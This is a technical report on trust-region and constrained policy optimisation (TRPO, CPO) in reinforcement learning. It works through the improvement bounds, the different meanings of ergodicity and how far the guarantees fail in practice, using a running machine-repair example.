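# Trust-region and constrained policy optimisation: improvement guarantees, ergodicity assumptions and their limits

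## Policies, returns and Markov chains: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program follows a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy step by step, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network. Each step is risky because all the data come from the old policy, and a new policy that behaves very differently will reach situations that those data barely cover. Trust-region methods therefore keep each new policy close to the last one, so that the old data still give a usable estimate of how well the new one will perform. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gave the approach its standard form, TRPO. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced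 CPO, which extends the approach to tasks that also set limits on expected costs, such as damage to a robot or harm to people near it.

TRPO and CPO both rest on theorems. In TRPO's idealised form, no update lowers the policy's true return, a property called monotonic improvement. The theory behind CPO also bounds how far one update can push a cost past its limit. The theorems' assumptions about the environment are harder to see, partly because authors use "ergodic" for several different properties.

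### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), a starting distribution over states, and a transition rule P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state. The definitions below assume finitely many states and actions.

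A small example can illustrate most of these terms. A machine is either running or down. While it runs, the operator can work carefully, which earns 1 per step and never breaks the machine, or fast, which earns 2 per step but breaks it half the time. A machine that is down needs one step of repair, which earns nothing, and then runs again. The policies "careful" and "fast" always choose the corresponding way of working.

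### Return, average reward and advantage

The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. If rewards have upper and lower limits, this sum is finite whatever the machine does. With γ = 0.9 and a machine that starts out running, the careful policy has a return of 10 and the fast policy about 13.8.

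The average reward drops the discount and asks what the policy earns per step over an unlimited run:

ρ(π) = the limit, as N grows, of E[ total reward in the first N steps ] / N

The careful policy earns 1 per step. The fast policy keeps the machine running two thirds of the time and so earns an average of 4/3 per step. As γ approaches 1, the scaled return (1 − γ)·J(π) tends to the average reward ρ(π). Zhang and Ross (2021) start from this classical result in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*. For the fast policy, the scaled return is 1.38 at γ = 0.9 and 1.338 at γ = 0.99.

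To improve a policy one has to know which actions are better than its usual ones. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under π, and Q(s,a) the expected return from taking action a there once and following π afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state, so the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy. Under the careful policy, V is 10 for a running machine and 9 for one that is down. One fast step followed by careful work forever is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 10.55, so the fast step has an advantage of 0.55. In the average-reward setting, Zhang and Ross subtract ρ(π) from every reward instead of discounting. The fast step's advantage is then 0.5, which the discounted advantage also approaches as γ approaches 1.

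How much an advantage matters depends on how often the policy visits the state in question. The discounted visitation distribution records this:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

This is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. For the policy fast, starting in the running state, the shares are 0.69 running and 0.31 down. Without discounting, the long-run shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Notation varies between papers, which can confuse comparisons of their constants. Schulman and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. They also write ρ for these frequencies and η for the return, whereas Zhang and Ross use ρ for the average reward.

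A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more added cost functions, each with a limit on its expected discounted sum. Achiam and colleagues define the task as finding the policy with the highest return among those that stay within every limit.

### How far apart two policies are

"Close to the last policy" needs a measure. In a single state, a policy is just a probability distribution over actions, and two measures of the gap between distributions p and q are in common use. The total variation (TV) distance is

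TV(p, q) = ½ · Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a)/q(a) )

which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the actions come from p. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and infinite when p uses an action that q never takes. The order of the arguments matters. TRPO measures from the old policy to the new and CPO from the new to the old, though for small steps the results nearly coincide.

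The proofs tend to produce bounds in TV, while the algorithms work with KL. Pinsker's inequality links them:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q)/2 )

Suppose the operator used to work fast half the time and now does so 60% of the time. The TV distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence from new to old is 0.0201, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.1003 on the TV distance, very close to the true value. The bound is much looser for large changes, and it is uninformative once KL exceeds 2, since TV cannot exceed 1. Schulman and colleagues use the weaker inequality TV² ≤ KL, which gives a bound of 0.142 in this example.

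A policy has one action distribution per state, so a single measure of the gap between two policies has to be either the maximum or an average over states. An average over the states that the current policy visits is far easier to estimate from data. Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages because the square root is concave, so the average TV distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. The trust region of radius δ is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

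### Fixing a policy gives a Markov chain

Once the policy stays fixed, nobody is deciding anything any more. The action probabilities fold into the transition rule:

Pπ(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

Fixing a policy gives a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. With rewards attached, the chain becomes a Markov reward process, which *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses. Under the careful policy, the machine's chain stays at "running" for ever. Under the fast policy, it goes from "running" to "down" half the time and always comes back. A decision problem therefore contains one chain for each policy, and an assumption about "the environment" is often an assumption about all of these chains.

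A chain is irreducible if every state can reach every other in some number of steps. The fast chain is irreducible, but the careful one isn't because it never goes down. A chain is aperiodic if the possible return times to each state share no common divisor above 1. The simplest periodic chain has two states and swaps between them at every step, so it can return to its start only after an even number of steps. An irreducible chain is aperiodic if at least one state has some chance of staying put.

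A state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return to it, and transient if the chain may never return. Recurrent states form classes in which every state can be reached from every other, and the chain never leaves a class once it enters. Under the careful policy, "running" is a recurrent class by itself and "down" is transient, because the machine can be down only at the start.

A distribution d over states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged:

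d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) · Pπ(s′|s)

For fast, the shares 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy this condition, because half of 2/3 plus all of 1/3 is again 2/3. A finite chain with exactly one recurrent class has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state, whatever the starting state. If the chain is also aperiodic, the probability that it is in state s converges to d(s) as the number of steps grows. A chain with two recurrent classes has many stationary distributions, and the class it ends up in can depend on where it started.

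How quickly a chain approaches its stationary distribution matters as well as the distribution itself. Kemeny's constant κ is the mean number of steps a chain needs to reach a target state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. It does not depend on the starting state. If the target is the starting state, we count the time to return to it. With this convention, a two-state chain that leaves one state with probability p and the other with probability q has κ = 1 + 1/(p + q). The fast chain has κ of about 1.7. A chain that switches only once in a hundred steps on average has κ = 51, and its starting state influences its distribution for correspondingly longer.

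### Four nested classes of problem

In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) set out the usual classification of decision problems by the Markov chains their policies create. Each class contains the one before it.

An MDP is ergodic if every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. The machine as described is not ergodic, because the careful chain never visits "down". It would be ergodic if careful work also broke the machine one step in ten, because every policy would then visit both states and a running machine would sometimes stay running.

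An MDP is unichain if every policy's chain has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. The original machine is unichain because, whatever the operator does, a machine that is down gets repaired and enters the same recurrent class. In a unichain MDP, each policy's average reward is the same from every starting state. The property is hard to confirm for a large MDP because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard in general.

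A Markov decision process is weakly communicating if it has a closed set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, plus perhaps some states that are transient under every policy. A simple example has two rooms and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent can get from either room to the other by moving, so the process is weakly communicating. It is not unichain, because the policy that always stays creates two recurrent classes, one per room. If the reward is 1 per step in one room and 0 in the other, the always-stay policy has an average reward of 1 or 0 depending on where the agent starts, but the best policy has an average reward of 1 from either room.

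If fast work instead wrecks the machine permanently half the time, "scrapped" becomes a state with no exit under any policy, while "running" is also a recurrent class under the careful policy. The best attainable average reward then depends on the starting state, and is 1 from running and 0 from scrapped. This problem is multichain and belongs to none of the narrower classes. Lee and Ryu's definition of multichain requires only one or more recurrent classes, so it covers every MDP and adds no assumption. Elsewhere, the term often means that an MDP is not unichain.

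### Three properties that go by the name of ergodicity

Zhang and Ross use "ergodicity" for the condition that defines the ergodic class above, namely that every stationary policy creates an irreducible, aperiodic chain. This report calls it chain ergodicity. The assumption is strong because it covers the worst policies as well as the good ones.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodic" in a weaker sense, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. They base their account of safe exploration on this property, reachability. Chain ergodicity implies reachability, but the converse fails in the two-room example, where each room can be reached from the other but the policy "always stay" never leaves the room it starts in.

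Baumann and colleagues define ergodicity as a property of the rewards under one fixed policy. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward along a single endless run equals the average over many runs at a given time step. This can fail even where reachability holds. For example, if a coin toss decides which of the two rooms an agent starts in and the agent always stays there, the average reward over many runs is ½, but no single run averages ½. They prove that an aperiodic chain with one recurrent class is enough for the two averages to agree in the limit. The averages agree at every time step if an ergodic chain also starts from its stationary distribution. Neither condition is necessary, because a constant reward makes the averages equal on any chain.

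This difference in meaning helps to explain an apparent disagreement about how realistic the assumption is. Zhang and Ross write that most MDPs of practical interest are ergodic or aperiodic unichain, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel write that ergodicity rarely holds in interesting practical problems, because physical systems break. Both claims can be true of the same machine. If every way of operating it carries a small chance of breaking it permanently, the chain under every policy ends in the broken state. The problem is then unichain and aperiodic, but it fails reachability. Every policy also has an average reward of zero, so a problem can meet the unichain condition even when the average-reward criterion cannot distinguish good policies from bad.

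A smaller complication is that texts differ on whether an ergodic chain must be aperiodic. LibreTexts' *Ergodic Markov Chains* requires only that every state can reach every other, so a chain that alternates between two states is ergodic. Lecture slides with the same title, *Ergodic Markov Chains* (2005), reserve the word "regular" for chains in which some power of the transition matrix has only positive entries, a condition that rules out periodic chains. *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* likewise defines an ergodic MDP by irreducibility alone. Baumann and colleagues require an ergodic chain to be aperiodic, but the definition of an ergodic MDP they adopt does not mention aperiodicity.

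The choice of definition makes little difference for long-run averages. The swapping chain spends half its time in each state, and the law of large numbers in LibreTexts applies to it, as it does to every irreducible chain. The choice matters a good deal for claims about a particular step, because the swapping chain's starting state determines exactly where it will be at step 1,000. From here on, "ergodic chain" means a chain that is both irreducible and aperiodic. The question for each guarantee that follows is whether its proof requires chain ergodicity, reachability, reward ergodicity or none of them.

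## The bound that guarantees improvement

Suppose the available data come from a policy π, and a training algorithm proposes a new policy π′. The surest way to find out whether π′ has a higher expected return J than π is to run it, but running every candidate would be slow, and on a physical robot it could be dangerous. The theorems behind TRPO and CPO instead give a lower bound on J(π′), built mostly from quantities that can be estimated from π's data. If the bound is at least J(π), the update cannot reduce the expected return.

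### An exact formula for the change in return

The derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Write A(s,π′) for the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s:

A(s,π′) = Σₐ π′(a|s) · A(s,a)

The advantages are those of the old policy, so A(s,π) is zero in every state. The performance difference identity is then

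J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) · A(s,π′)

where d′ is the visitation distribution of the new policy. The proof is short. An action's advantage is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V belongs to the old policy. Follow π′ from the start and add up these terms, weighting step t by γᵗ. Each later V appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so only −V(s₀) and the discounted rewards of π′ remain. Their expected sum is J(π′) − J(π). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears when the sum over steps becomes a sum over states, because the definition of d′ includes a factor 1 − γ.

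The machine from the previous section can serve as a check. At γ = 0.9, a fast step has an advantage of 0.55 over careful work while the machine is running. When the machine is down there is no choice to make, so the advantage is zero. Under the fast policy, the machine runs for 0.69 of the discounted time. The product 10 × 0.69 × 0.55 is 3.8, which matches the difference between the two returns, 13.8 and 10.

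If A(s,π′) is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall, whatever d′ is. This is why exact policy iteration, which switches to the best action in every state at once, improves the policy. But with a neural network and noisy estimates, A(s,π′) will almost certainly be negative in some states, and the change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits them. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result that a greedy policy built on value estimates wrong by up to e can lose as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e at γ = 0.99.

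An algorithm cannot directly maximise the right-hand side of the identity, because d′ depends on the candidate policy in a complicated way. Changing the action in one state alters which states are visited for the rest of the run, so estimating d′ for a candidate essentially means running it.

### Using the old policy's visits instead

The usual way out is to replace d′ with d, the visitation distribution of the old policy. This gives the surrogate objective:

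L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · A(s,π′)

Only the action probabilities of π′ enter this formula, and the algorithm can compute those without running π′. For policies that depend smoothly on their parameters, L also agrees with J to first order around the old policy, so their values and gradients match there. This follows from applying the product rule to the identity. A small change in the parameters alters both d′ and A(s,π′), but the change in d′ is multiplied by A(s,π), which is zero, so the shift in state visits affects the return only at second order.

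Suppose the careful operator now works fast a fraction α of the time. At γ = 0.9, the surrogate predicts a gain of 5.5α, and the true gain is 5.5α/(1 + 0.45α). For α = 0.1 the two are close, at 0.55 and 0.526. If the operator switches completely to fast work (α = 1), the surrogate predicts 5.5 but the true gain is 3.8, because the old policy's data contain no time spent on repairs.

A matching gradient shows which way to move. As Schulman and colleagues point out, it gives no guidance on how far.

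### The bound for mixtures

Kakade and Langford answered the question of distance for one kind of update. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy σ whose actions look better on average and mixes a little of it into the old one:

π′(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · σ(a|s)

Let ε be the largest absolute value of A(s,σ) in any state. Then

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ Σₛ d(s)·A(s,σ) − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

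The first term in the brackets is the surrogate's estimate, and the second is a penalty for the shift in visits. The derivation of the penalty treats the mixed policy as taking each action from σ with probability α and from π otherwise. Until σ first acts, the state has the same distribution as under π. The probability that σ has acted at least once before step t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Once σ has acted, the proof assumes the worst case, in which A(s,σ) is −ε where the old policy's visits would have given +ε, a loss of 2ε. Discounting the expected losses, adding them over all steps and multiplying by α gives the penalty.

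This worst case can occur. Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state example makes the bound exact for every α, but they don't give the example. The following one works. An agent starts in state X, where the old policy stays put and earns nothing. The policy σ earns a reward of 1 there and moves to state Y, which has no exit. In Y the old policy again earns nothing, but σ loses 1 at every step. The old policy's data contain only X, where σ has an advantage of 1, so the surrogate is highest for a complete switch to σ. At γ = 0.99 it predicts a gain of 100 from that switch. The true result is a loss of 98, which is exactly the figure the bound gives.

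### From mixtures to any policy

Mixtures are awkward in practice. A neural network's weights define one policy, and the average of two such policies is usually not one that the same network can represent. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary stochastic policies by replacing the mixing weight with a distance. Let D be the largest TV distance between π and π′ in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The final version of the TRPO paper, from April 2017, gives

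J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4γ·A_max/(1 − γ)² · D²

The distance is squared. An earlier version, which minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, has 2 in place of 4. The coin-tossing argument shows where the 4 comes from. A mixture with weight α changes the expected advantage in a state by at most αε. A general change of size D can move probability from the worst action to the best, which changes the expected advantage by up to 2D·A_max. The rest of the proof is nearly the same. Both policies run with the same random numbers, so they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D at each step, and the loss is counted from the first disagreement onwards.

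Since TV² ≤ KL, the largest KL divergence over states can replace D² without changing the constant. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) uses the sharper Pinsker inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, so its constant is 2 again, but for a different reason. Even then, the coefficient is 19,800·A_max at γ = 0.99.

The largest distance over all states is a poor quantity to work with. If the set of states is unknown, nobody can compute it, and in a large problem one unusual state can dominate it. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced it with the average distance over the states that the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues then made the result the foundation of CPO, and they credit Peter Chen with deriving an equivalent bound independently. Write TV(s) for the distance between the two policies in state s, and ε′ for the largest absolute value of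 A(s,π′) over all states. The bound is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · [ A(s,π′) − 2γε′/(1 − γ) · TV(s) ]

This bound uses TV to the first power where TRPO's uses its square, but it is no weaker for small steps because ε′ also shrinks as π′ approaches π, being at most 2D·A_max. Substituting 2D·A_max for ε′ and D for the average of TV(s) gives exactly the TRPO bound, including the factor of 4. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the average TV gives a version of the bound in terms of KL divergence.

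### Why 1/(1 − γ) appears twice

The proof of the averaged bound works by measuring how far the visits can shift. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity leaves an error of

1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ [d′(s) − d(s)] · A(s,π′)

This is at worst −1/(1 − γ) · ε′ · Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)|, so it remains to bound the last sum.

Let P and P′ be the transition matrices of the two policies' chains, arranged so that multiplying a distribution by P moves it forward one step. If μ is the starting distribution, the definition of d becomes d = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix. The same formula with P′ gives d′, and a few lines of algebra lead to

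d′ − d = γ · (I − γP′)⁻¹ · (P′ − P) · d

Read the right-hand side from right to left. Start from the old policy's visits, take one step under each policy, and record the difference (P′ − P)d. Its entries have a total absolute size of at most twice the average TV distance, because two policies can send the agent to different places only as often as they act differently. The inverse matrix equals I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, and it carries this disturbance through all later steps. A step of a Markov chain moves probability around but never creates any, so the whole series enlarges the disturbance by at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

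Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s)·TV(s)

One of the two factors comes from the performance difference identity and turns an average advantage per step into a total over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The other comes from the change in which states the policy visits, because one changed action can affect every state that follows.

The second factor is often far too pessimistic. When the operator of the machine works fast one step in a hundred, the inequality allows the visits to shift by 0.18. They shift by only 0.009, because a broken machine is running again after one step of repair. The penalty also allows for advantages of opposite signs in different states, which the machine doesn't have. Altogether, the penalty is about forty times the surrogate's actual error.

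### Why maximising the floor cannot lower the return

Call the lower bound M(π′), with J(π) moved to the right-hand side. It has two properties: M(π′) is never above J(π′), and M(π) equals J(π), since both the surrogate gain and the penalty vanish when nothing changes. Now let the next policy be the one that maximises M. Then

J(π′) ≥ M(π′) ≥ M(π) = J(π)

and the return has not fallen. The algorithm then collects new data, builds a new M around the new policy and repeats. Schulman and colleagues identify this as an instance of majorisation-minimisation, a family of methods that includes the expectation-maximisation algorithm from statistics. For a quantity to be maximised the same scheme goes by the name minorisation-maximisation, which *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in its restatement of the TRPO guarantee with a TV penalty.

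The guarantee holds for any π′ with M(π′) ≥ M(π), so an imperfect search still gives a valid update. Achiam observes that it also holds when the search covers only the policies that a particular neural network can represent, because the old policy is always among them.

The form of the penalty affects whether the bound allows any improvement. For a short step in a good direction, the surrogate's gain is proportional to the length of the step. If the penalty is proportional to the square of that length, it is smaller than the gain for a short enough step, so some improvement is always available. Achiam's 2016 algorithm loses this property because it replaces ε′ with A_max, which does not shrink with the step, to keep the penalty coefficient the same for all candidates. Leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − γ), the penalty becomes 2γ·A_max/(1 − γ) per unit of TV distance, while the surrogate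 can gain at most 2·A_max per unit. When γ is at least one half, no candidate scores better than the old policy, so the policy never changes and the return neither falls nor rises.

Monotonic improvement also does not imply that training ends with a good policy. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Until then every estimated advantage is zero, so no change to the policy increases the estimated surrogate. They also bound how far the current policy can fall short of the best one when no policy has an average advantage above e over the states the current policy visits. With returns and advantages on the same scale, the shortfall is at most e/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio, across states, of the best policy's visit frequency to the current policy's. This ratio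 can be enormous if the best policy spends its time in states the current one hardly ever reaches.

### How small the guaranteed steps are

Take γ = 0.99 and a policy σ with the same positive expected advantage A in every state. Suppose also that σ never chooses an action that π might choose, so that mixing it in with weight α gives a TV distance of exactly α. The new policy's expected advantage is αA everywhere, and the CPO bound becomes

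J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 100·αA − 19,800·α²A

The right-hand side is positive only for α below about 0.005 and peaks near α = 0.0025, where the guaranteed gain is 0.126A. Kakade and Langford's bound gives the same expression if 1 − γ replaces the slightly larger 1 − γ(1 − α) in the penalty. Without this simplification, their limit on α is (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.010. Under TRPO's theorem, which has a constant of 4, α can be at most 0.0025.

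The caution is unnecessary in this example because σ is better by A in every state. The identity gives a true gain of 100·αA for any α, so a complete switch would gain 100A, nearly 800 times the best guaranteed gain. The bound cannot guarantee more because the trap with states X and Y has the same average advantage under the old visits and the same ε. The table compares the two cases for A = 1.

| Weight α | True change if σ is better everywhere | True change in the trap | Change guaranteed by the CPO bound |
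|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.151 | 0.126 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 | −0.98 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | −0.66 | −5.92 |
| 1 | 100 | −98 | −19,700 |

The surrogate predicts the figures in the second column for both cases. In the trap, the return begins to fall once α exceeds 0.010, so the original mixture bound is tight there and the simplified one is too strict by a factor of about two. A less cautious guarantee would need information that rules out traps, which the old policy's visits do not provide.

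The permitted weight is roughly proportional to 1 − γ, so a longer planning horizon means smaller steps. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the mixing weight as δ(1 − γ). It also proposes a bound for unrestricted policy updates that does not scale down the advantage in this way and accounts for the average error of the value estimates. In practice, TRPO keeps the surrogate but takes much larger steps than the theorem permits.

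### What the guarantee assumes

The TRPO and CPO bounds use the true advantages, which an algorithm can only estimate. Schulman and colleagues leave estimation error out of their theory, noting that Kakade and Langford had dealt with it. In the sampled version of conservative policy iteration, the algorithm looks for a policy whose average advantage is within a tolerance e of the best available. It estimates that advantage to within e/3, stops if the estimate is below 2e/3, and otherwise updates. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with high probability each update raises the scaled return (1 − γ)·J by at least e²/(72R), and the algorithm stops within 72R²/e² rounds because the scaled return cannot exceed R.

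Achiam's 2016 paper handles errors in the estimated advantages by enlarging the penalty. If the estimates in state s are wrong by at most c(s), the factor multiplying TV(s) grows from 2γε′/(1 − γ) to 2c(s) + 2γε′/(1 − γ). The added 2c(s) does not shrink as the step gets shorter, so when the errors are large compared with the advantages, the bound may not guarantee improvement for any step, however small.

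A harder problem is that ε′ is still a maximum over states, including states the old policy has never visited, even though the policy distance is now an average. Suppose that σ loses 10 per step in state Y instead of 1. The largest safe weight would fall from 0.010 to 0.001, but no amount of data from the old policy could reveal this, since the data contain only X. Achiam suggests using either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too cautious, or a reasonable guess, which may let the return fall.

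The proofs do not require ergodicity. They need only that γ is below 1 and that each state's transition probabilities sum to one, which is enough for the series in the visitation argument to converge. The mixture bound holds with equality even in the trap example, which lacks both chain ergodicity and reachability. There, X and Y are separate recurrent classes under the old policy, and Y can never be left once entered.

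## Trust-region policy optimisation: turning the bound into an algorithm

An algorithm that followed the TRPO theorem exactly would maximise the surrogate minus the KL penalty, and at γ = 0.99 it would barely change the policy. With the constant of 4 from the final TRPO paper, the penalty is 39,600·A_max times the largest KL divergence in any state. The surrogate's gain is at most about 141·A_max times the square root of that divergence. A new policy can therefore improve on the old one under this penalised objective only if its KL divergence stays below 0.000013 in every state. TRPO allows an average of 0.01, nearly 800 times as much. Schulman and colleagues made a series of replacements to get a working algorithm, and each one gives up part of the proof.

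### From a penalty to a trust region

A smaller coefficient would shrink the oversized penalty, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit, maximising L(π′) subject to a KL divergence of at most δ in every state. The right coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, because a penalty trades KL against reward, whereas a given δ allows the same divergence in every task.

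Replacing the theoretical penalty with a limit removes the guarantee of improvement. Under the penalty, the algorithm changes the policy only if the predicted gain exceeds the worst possible error, whereas the limit lets it move roughly to the edge of the permitted region however small the predicted gain is.

Limiting the divergence in every state is also impractical, because it requires one constraint per state. TRPO therefore limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. This average can miss harmful changes, as in the trap from the previous section, where the policy σ earns 1 in the starting state X but then loses 1 at every step in Y. If δ = 0.01 applies in every state, the new policy can follow σ just under 1% of the time in each, and the return still rises by 0.007. The average covers only X, because the old policy never visits Y. It therefore allows the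 new policy to follow σ all the time in Y, in which case the return falls by 49. That change does not improve the surrogate, but a neural network uses the same weights in both states, so an update aimed at X can also alter the policy in Y.

Using the average was a heuristic in 2015. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound in 2017 that partly justifies it, but the problem in Y remains, because following σ there raises the largest expected advantage in the bound from about 0.01 to 1.

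The remaining replacement is samples for exact values. The data contain actions from the old policy, so the algorithm reweights them to estimate how the new one would do:

Σₐ π′(a|s)·A(s,a) = E[ π′(a|s)/π(a|s) · A(s,a) ], with a drawn from π

Schulman and colleagues tried two schemes for estimating the surrogate from samples. The simpler one, called "single path", runs the policy and adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. This gives an estimate of Q, which can replace the advantage because the change only shifts the surrogate by a constant. The other, called "vine", returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers in every branch so that luck accounts for less of the difference between actions. Its estimates are much less noisy, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any state. The theorem does not cover the error in the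 estimated surrogate under either scheme.

### Computing the step

Let x be the change in the network's weights. For small x, the surrogate's gain is close to gᵀx, where g is its gradient. The average KL divergence is zero at x = 0 and never negative, so it has no linear term there and is close to ½xᵀFx. The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. Maximising gᵀx subject to ½xᵀFx ≤ δ has an exact solution:

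x = √( 2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g ) · F⁻¹g

F measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour. Suppose the machine operator works fast with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the policy's only weight. Then F = p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, a KL limit of 0.01 allows θ to change by 0.28. When p is 0.99, the same limit allows a change of 1.42, because θ has much less effect on behaviour there.

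The direction F⁻¹g is called the natural gradient, and Kakade had used it for reinforcement learning more than a decade before TRPO. The two methods differ in step length. Kakade's method multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed number λ, so the KL divergence of an update is about ½λ²·gᵀF⁻¹g and grows with the gradient. TRPO instead rescales each step to have the same KL divergence. With the identity matrix in place of F, the same problem gives the ordinary policy gradient.

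Computing F⁻¹ directly is infeasible for a large network. Schulman and colleagues' network for Atari games had 33,500 weights, so F would have over a billion entries. They used the conjugate gradient method, which solves Fs = g approximately by repeatedly multiplying vectors by F, without forming F itself. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten iterations were enough, and more did not speed up learning. Computing the products on a tenth of the data reduced their total computation to roughly that of one gradient.

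The last part is a line search. The algorithm scales the direction s so that the quadratic approximation predicts a KL divergence of δ, then checks the actual surrogate and the actual KL divergence. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence is above δ, it shortens the step and tries again. For the operator who works fast 99% of the time, lowering θ by 1.42 brings p to 0.96. The KL divergence is 0.017 instead of the predicted 0.01, so the search would shorten this step. Without the search, Schulman and colleagues saw occasional large steps that ruined the policy. But the check uses the same batch of data that determined the step, so it catches errors in the approximation but not errors due to sampling.

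### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots (a swimmer, a hopper and a walker) and on balancing a pole on a cart. They set δ to 0.01 throughout and averaged five runs of each algorithm on each task. Each update used 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and a million each for the hopper and the walker. Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions of any method tested.

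The comparison with the natural gradient is the most informative because the method differs from single-path TRPO only in how it sets the step size. Schulman and colleagues tried step sizes for the natural gradient in factors of three and kept the best. It performed well on the two easier tasks, but never produced a gait that moved the hopper or the walker forward. Five runs per task is a small sample, though a complete failure on two tasks is harder to attribute to chance than a small difference in scores.

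"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test the limit on the maximum KL divergence only on the cart-pole task, where the policy had six weights. The method learned somewhat more slowly with this limit than with the limit on the average KL divergence, and the paper concludes that the two limits have similar effects. A result from such a small policy on a simple task is weak evidence that the same holds for large networks, in which an update is more likely to have side effects in states the data do not cover.

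TRPO's results on Atari games were mixed. It was trained on seven games from screen images, with one run per game for each of its two sampling schemes. The better of the two scores beat deep Q-learning, the best-known method at the time, on four games. On Q*bert, TRPO scored 7,733 against deep Q-learning's 1,952, but on Breakout it scored only 34 against 168. A method that combined tree search with supervised learning beat TRPO on all seven games. Schulman and colleagues warned that scores varied substantially between runs, so these figures are not enough to rank the methods. Still, one algorithm with the same settings learned all seven games to some degree.

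### What remains of the guarantee

Achiam and colleagues worked out what a trust-region step still guarantees. The old policy lies inside the trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy in the region has a gain of at least zero. Only the penalty in their bound can then make the right-hand side negative. The average TV distance is at most √(δ/2), which gives

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε′/(1 − γ)²

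where ε′ is again the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε′ = 1, the bound permits a fall of about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100 or drop below 0, so the bound rules out nothing at all. To exclude even a fall of 100, δ would have to be about 0.00005. The usual δ allows an average TV distance of 0.07, about 14 times the largest step with a guaranteed gain in the mixture example.

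The bound is so loose that it gives no evidence that returns actually fall. Schulman and colleagues make an empirical claim in the TRPO abstract, that the algorithm "tends to give monotonic improvement". Whether it does depends on how good the surrogate is in practice.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this on simulated robots. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state–action pairs. These estimates correlated poorly with a reference gradient from ten million pairs, and the correlation fell as training went on, sometimes to zero or below. The learned value function, from which the algorithm computes advantages, was off by about 50% on a walking task. Early in training, steps that raised the surrogate also raised the true reward, but later they often lowered it.

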